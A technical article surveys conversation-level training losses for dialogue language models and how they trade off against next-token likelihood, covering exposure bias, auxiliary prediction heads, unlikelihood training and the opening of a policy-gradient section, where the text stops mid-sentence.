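# Conversation-level training losses and their trade-offs with next-token likelihood

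## What next-token training measures and what it misses in a conversation

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on large amounts of recorded text, adjusting its parameters to make that text more probable. The number they minimize is the training loss, and the usual loss scores one small piece of text at a time. A conversation-level training loss instead scores something that only shows over several turns, such as whether an assistant repeats itself, whether the user reached a goal, or whether a judge who reads the whole exchange approves of it. Researchers mostly use such losses together with the ordinary one, or after it, and the recurring worry is that they make the model's replies less fluent or relevant. How much they can add depends on what the ordinary loss already covers, which is more than people tend to assume.

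### The ordinary loss

A model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. The training loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the record. This loss, measured in nats, is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.693 for a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The sum of these losses is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL.

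In next-token training, the model predicts each token from the recorded text before it, even where it would have written something different. This is called teacher forcing, a term that Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, credit to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. Suppose the recorded reply is "Your parcel left on Monday", and after "Your parcel" the model puts most of its probability on "arrives". The loss penalizes the small probability it gave to "left", and the model then makes its next prediction from "Your parcel left". *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes this constant return to the recorded text as a "comfort zone" in which the model never has to deal with its own mistakes.

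In a dialogue, write $u_j$ for the user's $j$-th turn, $x_j$ for the model's reply to it, and $T_j$ for the number of tokens in that reply. The loss for one conversation of $J$ exchanges is

$$L_{\mathrm{NLL}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{t=1}^{T_j}\log p_\theta\left(x_{j,t}\mid u_1,x_1,\dots,u_j,x_{j,1},\dots,x_{j,t-1}\right).$$

The user's tokens appear only to the right of the bar. Practitioners call this masking, because the user's turns serve as context but errors in predicting them don't count towards the loss. Boyd, Puri and colleagues (2020), in *Large Scale Multi-Actor Generative Dialog Modeling*, trained models on Reddit threads this way, computing the loss only on a chosen speaker's turns. Their largest model, with 8.3 billion parameters, reached a perplexity of 13.14 on threads it had not seen. Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL per token, so this average was about 2.6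 nats. The average depends heavily on the kind of text. For GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal source code, it was about 0.99, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*. Even so, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes it as the measure AI companies should use to compare their models.

### Why the sum already covers the whole conversation

The next-token loss takes the whole conversation into account, even though it adds up single tokens. By the chain rule, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) correctly writes the loss as minus the log-probability of the entire sequence, but then misleadingly comments that it trains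 the model to pick the next word "without considering the whole sequence". The paper on *SEARNN*, a later method for training recurrent networks, correctly describes a sequence-level loss built from token-level probabilities.

The double sum above is therefore the negative log-probability of the model's whole side of the conversation, with each reply conditioned on what the user had said by then. A model that fitted the data perfectly would match the recorded assistant's probabilities at every point. If users responded as the recorded users did and the model's replies were sampled from those probabilities, every kind of conversation would occur exactly as often as it does in the data. Every statistic of whole conversations would also match, including the rate of repetition across turns and the share of conversations that end with the problem solved.

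Something similar holds with finite data. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied imitation learning, in which a program learns to act from recordings of an expert; they count language modelling as a case of it. Take a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate models that includes the true source of the data, and pick the one with the lowest summed log loss on $n$ recorded trajectories (here, complete conversations). With probability at least $1-\delta$,

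$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. The two distributions here are over whole trajectories, one from the chosen model and one from the source. Any conversation-level score that runs from 0 to 1 can differ in its average by at most $D_H$ between the two. The length of the conversation does not appear in the bound. It could enter through the size of $\Pi$ if the model had separate parameters for every step, but transformers, the standard architecture, reuse the same ones throughout.

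The weak point is the assumption that some candidate model equals the true source, which no real model does. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) drops this assumption and examines how many times worse the learned model can be than the best one in its class. For next-token prediction, that factor grows with sequence length. A more robust variant keeps the growth roughly linear, and no next-token objective can do better than linear. A different kind of method could keep the factor constant if computation were unlimited.

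NLL already accounts for whole conversations, so the case for another loss has to rest on imperfect fit, on the trouble a model has continuing its own text, or on wanting conversations that the data do not contain.

### One question per conversation

A model can match the data turn by turn and still fit whole conversations imperfectly. Suppose that in the data, the assistant has two turns and asks exactly one question, which is equally likely to come in either turn. If a model has learned that each turn contains a question half the time, but not that the turns depend on each other, it will include a question in each turn with 50% probability, regardless of what it did in the other.

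| First turn | Second turn | Share in the data | Share from the coin-toss model |
|---|---|---|---|
| question | no question | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| no question | question | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| question | question | 0 | 1/4 |
| no question | no question | 0 | 1/4 |

Half of the coin-toss model's conversations are wrong, because a quarter contain two questions and a quarter contain none. The true source assigns probability one half to the pattern of questions in each recorded conversation, which contributes ln 2 to the NLL. The coin-toss model assigns the same pattern probability one quarter, which contributes ln 4. If the model otherwise predicts the wording as well as possible, its NLL is therefore higher by ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.693 nats per conversation, or about 0.0035 nats per token for two turns of 100 tokens each.

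This is a rise of less than 0.2% on a typical loss of about 2, and it would take perplexity from 7.39 to 7.41. By comparison, Boyd and colleagues reported that perplexity improved by 0.47 when the model could read a speaker's earlier comments. An engineer choosing between two versions of a model by average loss would not notice the one-question fault. Reading turns one at a time would not reveal it either, because questions appear in half of all first turns and half of all second turns, as they should.

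Although the fault is hard to see, next-token training does push against it. The whole 0.693 nats falls at the point in the second turn where the question either appears or doesn't, because there the model gives probability one half to something the first turn has already settled. With enough data and a model able to represent the rule, ordinary training would learn the rule. The fault survives when training stops too early, or when a model of limited size can reduce its loss more on other tokens.

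The number of questions in the exchange is a conversation-level quantity, meaning a number that one can compute only from several turns together. Adding a penalty on such a quantity to the main loss gives an auxiliary loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{NLL}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{aux}},$$

where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the extra term counts. If $N$ is the number of questions the model asks, one could penalise the average of $(N-1)^2$. The coin-toss model scores one half on this and the true source scores zero. Details matter here. Penalising the gap between the *average* of $N$ and 1 would do nothing at all, since the coin-toss model does ask one question on average.

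The penalty is also not enough on its own. A model that always asks its question in the first turn gets a perfect score on $(N-1)^2$, although it no longer resembles the data. The NLL term rules out that model, because the model gives probability zero to half of the recorded conversations and so has infinite loss. In this example, the same model minimizes both terms, and the penalty only makes training focus more on a feature that the NLL average dilutes.

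NLL stops matching the developer's goal when the developer wants something the data do not show, such as fewer questions. A model that leaves the question out of half its conversations, and follows the data in the rest, gives each recorded pattern a probability of one quarter. Its penalty is 0.693 nats, the same as the coin-toss model's. NLL penalizes the departure from the data whether it is an improvement or a mistake. Similarly, a model that fit Reddit threads perfectly would reproduce whatever the people in them did badly.

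Much of what developers want from an assistant is of this kind, and they add it after pretraining, the long first stage of next-token prediction. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which trains models on scored attempts to solve problems and to be helpful. In November 2026, Ivanov reported in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity, scores on an index of many benchmarks still rose over time, at 52% of the pace of the open-weight frontier. That figure includes every kind of progress outside pretraining, so it is weak evidence about conversation-level losses in particular, but it does show how much can change while the base model's average next-token loss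 stays the same.

### When the model continues its own text

Ranzato and colleagues coined the term "exposure bias" for the mismatch between training, where the model continues recorded text, and use, where it continues text that it wrote itself. One odd token produces a context unlike those in the training data, which makes the next prediction worse, and errors may accumulate. A perfectly fitted model would not have this problem, because its own text would look just like the recorded text. Exposure bias is therefore better understood as a way that an imperfect fit can become more harmful over a long output.

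An obvious remedy is to feed the model some of its own tokens during training. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* describes a scheme that starts with recorded tokens and gradually replaces them with the model's own. Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that the targets still come from the record, which can teach the model to repeat words. If the record reads "I took a long walk" and the model has already produced "I took a walk", the next target is "walk" again. They preferred to score whole outputs written by the model and use policy gradients to make high-scoring outputs more probable.

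Researchers have disagreed about how serious exposure bias is in practice. Arora and colleagues borrowed a bound from imitation learning. If a model's average error per token on recorded contexts is $\epsilon$, its total error over $T$ generated tokens lies between $T\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$. Perplexity reflects only $\epsilon$, so two models with equal perplexity can have very different total errors. They tested this by having a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters continue 20,000 Wikipedia article openings of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512 tokens. The accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length.

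Two things temper the result. Another GPT-2, fine-tuned on the articles, stood in for the true source of the text, and its probabilities are least trustworthy in the strange contexts that matter here. The error also depended heavily on how tokens were chosen. Always taking the most probable token gave 61% more error than a process without accumulation would have, while sampling from the model's probabilities gave 39% more. Sampling also lowered a measure of repeated four-token sequences from 0.90 to 0.19. So some of the looping in early systems came from how people chose tokens. The perfect-fit argument doesn't cover always taking the most probable token, because it assumes sampling.

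*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Neural Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found much less cause for concern. The study gave a transformer either real openings or openings it had written itself, and compared the continuations by BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with real text. Real openings improved the score by only 1 to 2%, and the advantage did not grow noticeably as the openings lengthened from 5 words to 30. Even when the words in the opening were shuffled, the model recovered and wrote passable sentences. But thirty words is short for a conversation. The test also misses most of what matters in a dialogue because, as He and colleagues acknowledge, this use of BLEU does not check whether a continuation fits its opening.

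Both experiments used models tiny by current standards. The best evidence on larger ones comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a clean history, models of over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and greater size did not prevent this. Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning and compare it to token-level exposure bias.

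The comparison is only partly right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models are finding the most likely continuation of the context, which is what next-token training rewards. After a string of wrong sums, that may well be another wrong sum. If so, a better fit would not remove the effect, and the real complaint is that developers want models to recover even when the data make more errors likely.

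Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The experiment does not establish whether training on task success was the cause, because these models also did not see their reasoning from earlier turns, and cutting the history helped the non-reasoning models too.

Later work suggests that the size of the effect varies a lot with the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tests the same range of Qwen3 models on a counter that goes up by one each turn, and the models keep the count correctly where they failed to keep the running total. On harder material, *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares accuracy on each problem with and without earlier mistakes in the context. For Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, the correlation between the two was close to zero in the condition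 with the most earlier errors, so its accuracy without mistakes in the context barely predicted its accuracy with them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, on different problems and with fewer errors, the correlation was 0.73.

### Token, reply, conversation

Papers in this area often call a loss "sequence-level" without saying how long the sequence is. In Ranzato and colleagues' work, the sequence was a single caption, translation or summary. The same kind of score for a chatbot covers a single reply, so a model can get a perfect score on every reply while asking for the same order number three times.

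A next-token score depends on one token, given the text before it. A whole-reply score, such as whether an answer is correct or polite, depends on all the tokens of one turn. A whole-conversation score depends on all the turns, including the user's responses to the model. A recorded conversation doesn't show how the user would have responded to a different reply.

In the one-question example, a grader of the second turn can find the fault only if they also see the first turn. A grader of the first turn has nothing to object to, because the conversation has not yet gone wrong. Showing a reply-level grader the history therefore catches only those conversation-level faults that become visible within a single reply.

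How much text a loss scores is also separate from whether the model continues its own text or recorded text. Scheduled sampling feeds the model its own tokens but still scores one token at a time. A loss can score a property of several turns while the model is conditioned on recorded dialogue, but exposure bias then remains.

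## Auxiliary losses computed on recorded dialogues

A conversation-level loss is easiest to add when it is computed on recorded dialogues, because nobody has to simulate a user and ordinary differentiation gives the gradient. Most of these losses use an extra output layer, called a head, that predicts something about the dialogue from the language model's internal state. Training the head to reduce its errors also changes the layers beneath it, which it shares with next-token prediction. Developers usually discard the head after training. Such a loss doesn't change which next-token probabilities fit the data best, so it conflicts with NLL only if the model is too small, or trains too briefly, to do well on both. Unlikelihood training, by contrast, acts directly on the next-token probabilities and can make them fit the data less well.

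### Predicting the words of the next reply

A bag-of-words loss trains the model to predict which words the next reply contains, in any order. Let $\phi$ be the vector in which the model represents the dialogue just before the reply $x$ begins. The head turns $\phi$ into a probability $q_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary, and the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{BoW}} = -\sum_{w\in x}\log q_w,\qquad q=\mathrm{softmax}(W\phi+b),$$

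where $W$ and $b$ are the head's parameters and softmax turns scores into probabilities that sum to 1. If the reply has $n$ tokens and $c_v$ of them are the token $v$, the gradient on $v$'s score is $nq_v-c_v$. Training therefore raises the score of a token that the head underestimates and lowers the score of one that it overestimates. The gradient continues through $W$ into $\phi$, and from there into the layers that process the history.

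The bag-of-words loss differs from next-token training because its head sees none of the reply. In next-token training, a model can guess "dozen" after "twenty dollars a" from the last few words. With the bag-of-words loss, it has to represent the content of the reply before seeing the first word.

*PLATO* (Bao, He et al., 2019) used the bag-of-words loss to train a dialogue model with a latent variable, a hidden label with 20 possible values. Many different replies can suit one context, and each value was meant to stand for one kind of reply. The bag-of-words head predicted the reply's words from the label's vector, which pushed the label to carry information about the reply. The total loss was the unweighted sum of NLL, the bag-of-words loss and a loss for telling the true reply from a random one.

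On Persona-Chat, a collection of small talk between people with assigned profiles, adding the label lowered perplexity from 13.1 to 12.3. Human raters scored replies from 0 to 2. Fluency barely changed (1.98 to 1.99), while coherence rose from 1.36 to 1.51 and informativeness from 1.04 to 1.70. BLEU fell, perhaps because a more specific reply is less likely to match the recorded one. The comparison removed the label altogether, so it doesn't show how much the bag-of-words loss contributed.

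Dey and Desarkar (2025), in *BoK*, objected that much of a reply's wording is accidental, and that NLL already teaches words like "the". Their bag-of-keywords loss uses the bag-of-words formula but sums only over keywords, which an automatic extractor picks from the recorded reply. From "What would the roses cost me?" it picks "roses" and "cost". They fine-tuned two models of about 770 million parameters each on the everyday conversations in DailyDialog, and scored the replies with BLEU-4, which counts shared sequences of up to four words. T5 scored 12.05 with NLL alone, 12.75 with the bag-of-words loss added, and 13.24 with the keyword loss added instead. DialoGPT, a GPT-2 model trained on Reddit threads, scored 11.68, 11.82 and 14.92 in the same order. An automatic score for understandability, their closest measure to fluency, stayed at 0.97 throughout.

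DialoGPT's large gain from the keyword loss looks odd. BLEU-4 stayed between 11.6 and 11.9 at loss weights from 0.05 to 0.2, about the same as without the loss, then jumped to 14.92 at 0.3. A small increase in the weight would normally change the score only slightly, and without repeated runs it is hard to rule out chance. T5's scores were closer to what one would expect, peaking at a weight of 0.1 and falling to 11.28 at 0.6, which is worse than without the loss.

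Human evaluators compared the keyword version of DialoGPT with the bag-of-words version on 50 DailyDialog examples. They preferred the keyword version overall in 46% of comparisons and the bag-of-words version in 34%. They did not compare either version with the plain model.

A set of keywords can capture a reply's topic but not which speaker should say what. In one published example, a customer asks what the roses would cost, and the head's top predictions include "dozen", "price" and "dollars". The model, playing the florist, replies that they cost $20 per dozen, then adds, as the customer might, that this sounds like a good deal to it. Both losses also cover only a single reply, so neither is a conversation-level loss in the full sense.

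### Putting shuffled turns back in order

A loss can cover several turns if the head has to predict something about how they fit together. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Simple and Effective Model for Multi-turn Response Generation*, started from an earlier finding that transformer dialogue models paid little attention to the order of words and utterances. They shuffled the utterances in a dialogue's history and trained the model to recover the original positions:

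$$L_{\mathrm{order}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(o_i\mid o_1,\dots,o_{i-1},\bar U).$$

Here $\bar U$ is the shuffled history of $n$ utterances, and $o_i$ is the original position of the utterance now in position $i$. Suppose the history is "My parcel is late", "What's the order number?" and "4417". The three utterances have six possible orders, so guessing gives a loss of ln 6 = 1.79 nats, or 0.60 per utterance. To do better, the model has to represent that "4417" answers the question.

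The encoder, the part of the model that processes the history, turns each word of the shuffled text into a vector. A small additional network sums the vectors within each utterance and outputs the utterances' original positions one by one. The gradient flows back through this network into the encoder, which the model also uses to generate replies. Zhao and colleagues combined this loss with three others, which trained the model to restore shuffled words, masked words and a masked utterance. They gradually reduced the weight of all four losses during training.

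The table gives perplexity on three datasets.

| Dataset | NLL only | NLL and all four tasks | All except utterance order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 46.58 | 38.60 | 38.69 |
| Persona-Chat | 37.16 | 33.23 | 33.24 |
| Ubuntu technical support | 57.32 | 40.94 | 52.04 |

The order task lowered perplexity substantially on the Ubuntu chats and barely changed it on the other two datasets, so there was no sign of a trade-off with likelihood. It still improved the replies on DailyDialog, where removing it lowered BLEU from 1.66 to 1.22 and the share of distinct word pairs from 15.0% to 9.8%.

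However, these models had only one encoder layer, and the benefit shrank as Zhao and colleagues added more. The four tasks together helped about as much as three to six extra layers, depending on the dataset. Order helps predict the next token, so training on NLL alone encourages a large enough model to learn it. The loss would probably help a current model very little.

### Predicting the decision that settles the task

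In some conversations, one decision determines whether the user gets what they want. *Context-Aware Language Modeling for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Snell, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studies one such task, flight booking. The customer has 12 requirements and the agent has a table of 30 flights. The agent must book a flight that meets all the requirements or say that there is none.

A language model can write a convincing booking conversation while ignoring the table. The cause is the same dilution that hid the one-question fault. The choice between 31 outcomes carries at most ln 31 = 3.4 nats in the whole conversation, and NLL averages it with every greeting, date and confirmation. Snell and colleagues therefore added a head that predicts the outcome directly:

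$$L_{\mathrm{action}} = -\log p(f^{*}\mid \tau, c),$$

where $\tau$ is the conversation, $c$ is the table and $f^{*}$ is the flight that the recorded agent recommended, or "no flight". The head makes this prediction at every token, and the loss averages over them. Its gradient strengthens whatever in the model connects the customer's wishes to the rows of the table.

CALM, a fine-tuned version of the smallest GPT-2, completed 88% of bookings with a simulated customer, equal to the reported human rate. A plain GPT-2 fine-tuned on successful conversations completed 38%. Without the extra loss, CALM completed 78%. CALM also used relabelling, which replaces the flight table in a recorded conversation with one for which the agent's choice was correct, and pretraining on a version of the task without dialogue. With the extra loss but neither of these techniques, it completed only 42%, little better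 than the plain GPT-2.

CALM scored slightly worse than the plain model on both perplexity (1.63 against 1.59) and BLEU (32.9 against 35.8), although Snell and colleagues conclude that it does not sacrifice language quality. The trade-off is worthwhile because CALM made more than twice as many correct bookings. These figures reflect all of CALM's changes together, so they don't isolate the effect of the auxiliary loss.

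*AuGPT* (Kulhánek, Hudeček and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar idea and found no benefit. Its GPT-2 system handles requests for hotels, trains and restaurants. The system writes down the user's requirements as text, uses them to query a database, and then writes its reply. With added heads that predicted the user's intent and the system's next action, its success rate with a simulated user was 59.2%, compared with 60.1% without them. Kulhánek and colleagues suggest that the model already represented the actions well enough. This makes sense, because NLL in their system is already computed on each token of the written requirements, whereas a plain booking dialogue contains no text describing the search through the table.

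A different head did help. They corrupted half the training examples, for instance by changing the requested day or price range to another valid value, and trained the head to detect the mismatch. Removing this consistency loss lowered both task success, from 60.1% to 57.1%, and BLEU, a rough measure of fluency, from 17.2 to 16.3.

### Predicting how a turn changes the dialogue

Labels like "the correct flight" exist only for well-defined tasks. For open conversation, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Conversations Are Not Flat*, used the model's own representation as the target. Their model, DialoFlow, places a special marker after each utterance, and the vector at that marker represents the dialogue so far. Call the vector before utterance $k$ the context $C_k$. The utterance's "semantic influence" is the change it makes:

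$$I_k = C_{k+1}-C_k.$$

An additional transformer layer takes $C_1,\dots,C_k$ and predicts the next context, $C'_{k+1}$. Subtracting $C_k$ gives a predicted influence, $I'_k$, before the model has written any of the utterance. If $s_k$ is the utterance and $s_{k,t}$ its $t$-th token, the total loss is

$$L=\sum_k \lVert C_k-C'_k\rVert^2-\sum_{k,t}\log p(s_{k,t}\mid I'_k)-\sum_{k,t}\log p(s_{k,t}\mid I'_k,s_{<k},s_{k,<t}).$$

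The squared distance trains the model to predict how the representation will change. With this term alone, the model could make all the context vectors identical and predict them perfectly, which would be useless. The middle term, a bag-of-words loss on the predicted influence, rules this out because a vector that never changes carries no information about the next utterance's words. The last term is NLL with the predicted influence as an additional input. All three terms are summed over the whole dialogue, and the gradient of each reaches the shared transformer.

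In human comparisons on DailyDialog, evaluators found DialoFlow's reply more relevant than DialoGPT's in 44% of cases and less relevant in 29%. They also found it more human-like, by 46% to 29%. But the two systems differ in more than their losses. When Li and colleagues removed both added loss terms and kept the architecture, BLEU-4 on a Reddit test set rose from 7.36 to 7.65, while NIST, a similar score that gives more credit for informative words, fell from 3.89 to 3.79. These changes are small and in opposite directions, so the extra losses explain little of DialoFlow's advantage on that test set.

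The test set was also poorly suited to detecting a conversation-level effect, because its histories averaged 1.47 utterances. Histories in DailyDialog averaged 4.66, but the removal experiment did not include that dataset.

DialoFlow was more impressive at evaluating chatbots than at generating replies. Li and colleagues compared the predicted and actual influence of each chatbot utterance in 2,200 conversations between people and 11 chatbots. The resulting score correlated at 0.9 with human ratings of the chatbots. That figure is imprecise because there were only 11 chatbots, but it suggests the representation captured something about how good conversations develop, even though training on it barely changed the replies.

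### Matching the usual moves in counselling

Each utterance can also be described by its function, or dialogue act, such as greeting, asking for detail or suggesting a solution. *Transition-Matrix Regularization for Next Dialogue Act Prediction in Counselling Conversations* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026) uses the frequencies with which one act follows another as a training target. The method trains a classifier that predicts the next act and generates no text, so there is no perplexity or fluency to report.

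The data are 76 German counselling role-plays with 5,457 utterances, each labelled with one of 60 acts. The procedure has four steps.

1. For every pair of acts $i$ and $j$, count how often $j$ follows $i$ in the training conversations. Divide by the total for $i$ to get a probability $T_{ij}$, and add $10^{-8}$ to every entry so that none is zero.
2. Give the classifier the dialogue so far. It outputs a probability $\hat p_j$ for each act that could come next.
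3. Look up the row of the matrix for the previous act $a_{t-1}$. Measure how far the prediction lies from that row by the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far one probability distribution lies from another.
4. Add this to the classifier's ordinary loss, the NLL of the act $a_t$ that followed in the record:

$$L=-\log \hat p_{a_t}+\lambda\sum_{j}\hat p_j\log\frac{\hat p_j}{T_{a_{t-1},j}}.$$

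Suppose a greeting in the corpus leads to another greeting 70% of the time and to a problem description 30% of the time, but never to a closing. The classifier predicts 50%, 30% and 20% for these three moves. The greeting contributes 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) = −0.17 to the divergence, and the problem description contributes nothing. The closing contributes 0.2 ln(0.2/10⁻⁸) = 3.36, so nearly the whole penalty comes from the one move that never follows a greeting in the corpus.

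The tiny constant therefore determines the penalty for any unseen transition, though Rudolph and colleagues treat it as a numerical safeguard. Each training set contains four fifths of the conversations, which gives roughly 4,300 transitions to fill 3,600 cells, so many cells must be empty by chance.

The matrix contains no information beyond the labels that the classifier already trains on. Given enough examples, a classifier that saw only the previous act would learn the same frequencies from its ordinary loss. The added term can therefore help only by making up for scarce data or a weak model, and the results are consistent with this. Rudolph and colleagues tested seven pretrained encoders of 110 million to 1 billion parameters. Average macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and counts every act equally, rose from 0.083 to 0.092, and weaker encoders tended to gain more in relative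 terms. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because they use the best settings on the test data, and the method had four non-zero weights to choose from while the baseline had only zero. Direct comparisons at $\lambda=0.5$ are more convincing, with improvements in 37 of 44 cases, 25 of them statistically significant. For comparison, GPT-5-mini scored 0.091 without any training on the task.

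On Switchboard, a corpus of English telephone calls, the method brought predicted transitions closer to recorded ones but made the classifier worse. At the highest weight, the distance between predicted and recorded transitions fell from 0.150 to 0.023, while macro-F1 dropped from 0.169 to 0.144. For 69% of the acts in the corpus, a plain statement is by far the most common successor. The penalty pushed predictions towards plain statements and away from rarer acts that were sometimes correct.

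The matrix covers only pairs of neighbouring acts, so the scope is also narrower than "dialogue flow" suggests. A counsellor could ask for detail and get an answer ten times in a row and still match the matrix. Rudolph and colleagues propose using the predicted acts to steer a language model but have not yet tested this.

### Making unwanted tokens unlikely

All the losses so far add something for the model to predict. Unlikelihood training instead lowers the probability of tokens that the developer does not want. If the model gives such a token probability $p$, the penalty is

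$$-\log(1-p).$$

The penalty is 2.30 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and only 0.01 for 0.01, so training concentrates on unwanted tokens that the model is likely to produce. The gradient lowers the unwanted token's score and spreads the freed probability over all the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. It contains no information about which of them would be right, so that has to come from NLL. The full loss is $L_{\mathrm{NLL}}+\alpha L_{\mathrm{UL}}$, where $L_{\mathrm{UL}}$ sums the penalties and $\alpha$ is their weight.

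A simple case shows when the two terms conflict. Suppose a token follows a certain context with frequency $q$ in the data, and the penalty applies to it every time that context comes up. The total loss is then lowest at

$$p=\frac{q}{1+\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the model produces the token half as often as people do. If people never produce it, $q$ is zero and there is no conflict.

In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to four faults in a small transformer pretrained on Reddit. For three of them, the model generated a reply to a recorded history. Depending on the fault, they then penalized tokens in word sequences repeated from earlier in the reply, tokens in sequences copied from the context, or words that the model used more often than people do, with a larger penalty for greater overuse.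 They computed the gradient from the token probabilities, holding the reply fixed.

Contradiction is harder to detect automatically, so Li and colleagues applied the penalty to recorded text. They used Dialogue NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence contradicts the other. They trained with NLL on the compatible pairs and penalised every token of the contradicting sentences.

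| Fault and test data | Text penalised | Targeted quantity | Human level | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition within a reply (long answers to questions) | model's own replies | 0.617 → 0.055 | 0.010 | 21.0 → 21.4 |
| Copying from the context (chat about Wikipedia passages) | model's own replies | 0.441 → 0.229 | 0.160 | 8.3 → 8.8 |
| Share of very common words (small talk) | model's own replies | 0.491 → 0.399 | 0.400 | 11.4 → 14.4 |
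| Perplexity of contradicting sentences (sentence pairs) | recorded sentences | 12.5 → 248.9 | – | 11.4 → 11.9 |

The last column gives perplexity on ordinary recorded dialogue or answers, where lower is better. Removing repetition did little harm to perplexity, as the formula would suggest, because people rarely repeat themselves within an answer. It also raised word overlap with the recorded answers from 0.130 to 0.183, and human judges preferred the result. But people who discuss a Wikipedia passage do quote it, so penalizing copying lowered word overlap from 0.368 to 0.346. Repetition within replies also rose, from 0.014 to 0.037. Penalizing one fault can worsen another, and a combined penalty gave a compromise between the two.

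The vocabulary result came with the largest increase in perplexity. Li and colleagues describe the increase as small, which is fair for the lower weights they tried. But matching the human share of common words required the highest weight, which raised perplexity by 3.0 points. That is 0.23 nats per token, more than sixty times the 0.0035 in the one-question example.

The plain model gave a neutral sentence lower perplexity than a contradicting one only 18% of the time, probably because contradictions reuse so many words from what they contradict. Unlikelihood training raised this to 78%. It also raised the perplexity of "I love running" after the statement "I do not like running though" from 25.5 to 226.9. The effect was weaker with full dialogues as context, where the perplexity of contradictions rose only from 35.9 to 63.5. Both tests measure how the model ranks sentences it is given,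 not how often it contradicts itself when it writes its own.

Of the four penalties, only those on copying and contradiction compare a reply with earlier turns. The copying penalty would penalise an assistant for asking for the order number again in the same words, but not for rewording the question. It would also penalise the assistant for reading the number back to the customer.

Later results were mixed. When Kulhánek and colleagues added a repetition penalty to their booking system, success with a simulated user rose from 59.3% to 60.1%, but the share of correct bookings fell from 90.8% to 85.7%. In a version trained on the full dataset, including dialogues with inconsistent labels, the penalty lowered BLEU from 17.5 to 15.8.

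### Where the record ends

Even when the model generates its own reply during unlikelihood training, nobody responds to it. The next training example begins with another recorded history, so exposure bias across turns remains.

Snell and colleagues found the same limit with relabelling. They could swap the flight table in a recorded conversation because the customer had never seen it and would have said much the same with any other table. They warn that this would fail for bargaining. If an agent ended up with a poor item, relabelling that item as valuable would make the conversation count as a success, but the agent got it mainly because of what the other person said, so the model would learn to rely on luck rather than to bargain well.

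A loss computed on recorded dialogues cannot measure how a different reply would have changed the rest of the conversation. Suppose the recorded agent asked for the customer's travel dates, but the model assigns a higher probability to asking about the budget. The loss can help the model represent the history, and it can make particular replies more or less likely. It cannot reward the budget question for leading to a quicker booking, or penalize it for causing an argument three turns later, because the record doesn't show what would have followed that question.

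## Turning one score for a whole conversation into a training signal

A model has to hold its own conversations to learn how one would have gone after a different reply. Developers let it talk to people or to a user simulator, a second model that plays the user. Each finished conversation gets a score, or reward, such as 1 if the user got what they wanted and 0 if they didn't.

A developer can't differentiate this reward directly, as they would NLL. NLL is a smooth function of the model's probabilities, but the reward depends on which words were randomly drawn. Suppose the model asks for an order number with probability 0.5 and otherwise guesses the answer, and the draw picks asking. Raising the probability to 0.501 almost always leaves the draw, the user's response and the reward unchanged. The reward's slope is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and the reward jumps when the draw changes.

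The average reward over many conversations changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. If asking always succeeds and guessing always fails, the average reward equals the probability of asking, so raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.501 raises the average reward by the same amount. Policy gradient methods estimate the slope of this average.

### The policy gradient

Let $\tau$ be a complete conversation, $R(\tau)$ its reward, and $p_\theta(\tau)$ the probability that it occurs when a model with parameters $\theta$ talks to the user. The average reward is $\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$, in which only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. Since $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta\nabla\log p_\theta$, its gradient is

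$$\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\right].$$

The right-hand side is an average over conversations, so a developer can estimate it from a sample. The estimate doesn't require the derivative of $R$, so the reward can come from a database check, a human rating or another model's evaluation.

By the chain rule of probability, the log-probability of a conversation splits into a part for the user and a part for the model:

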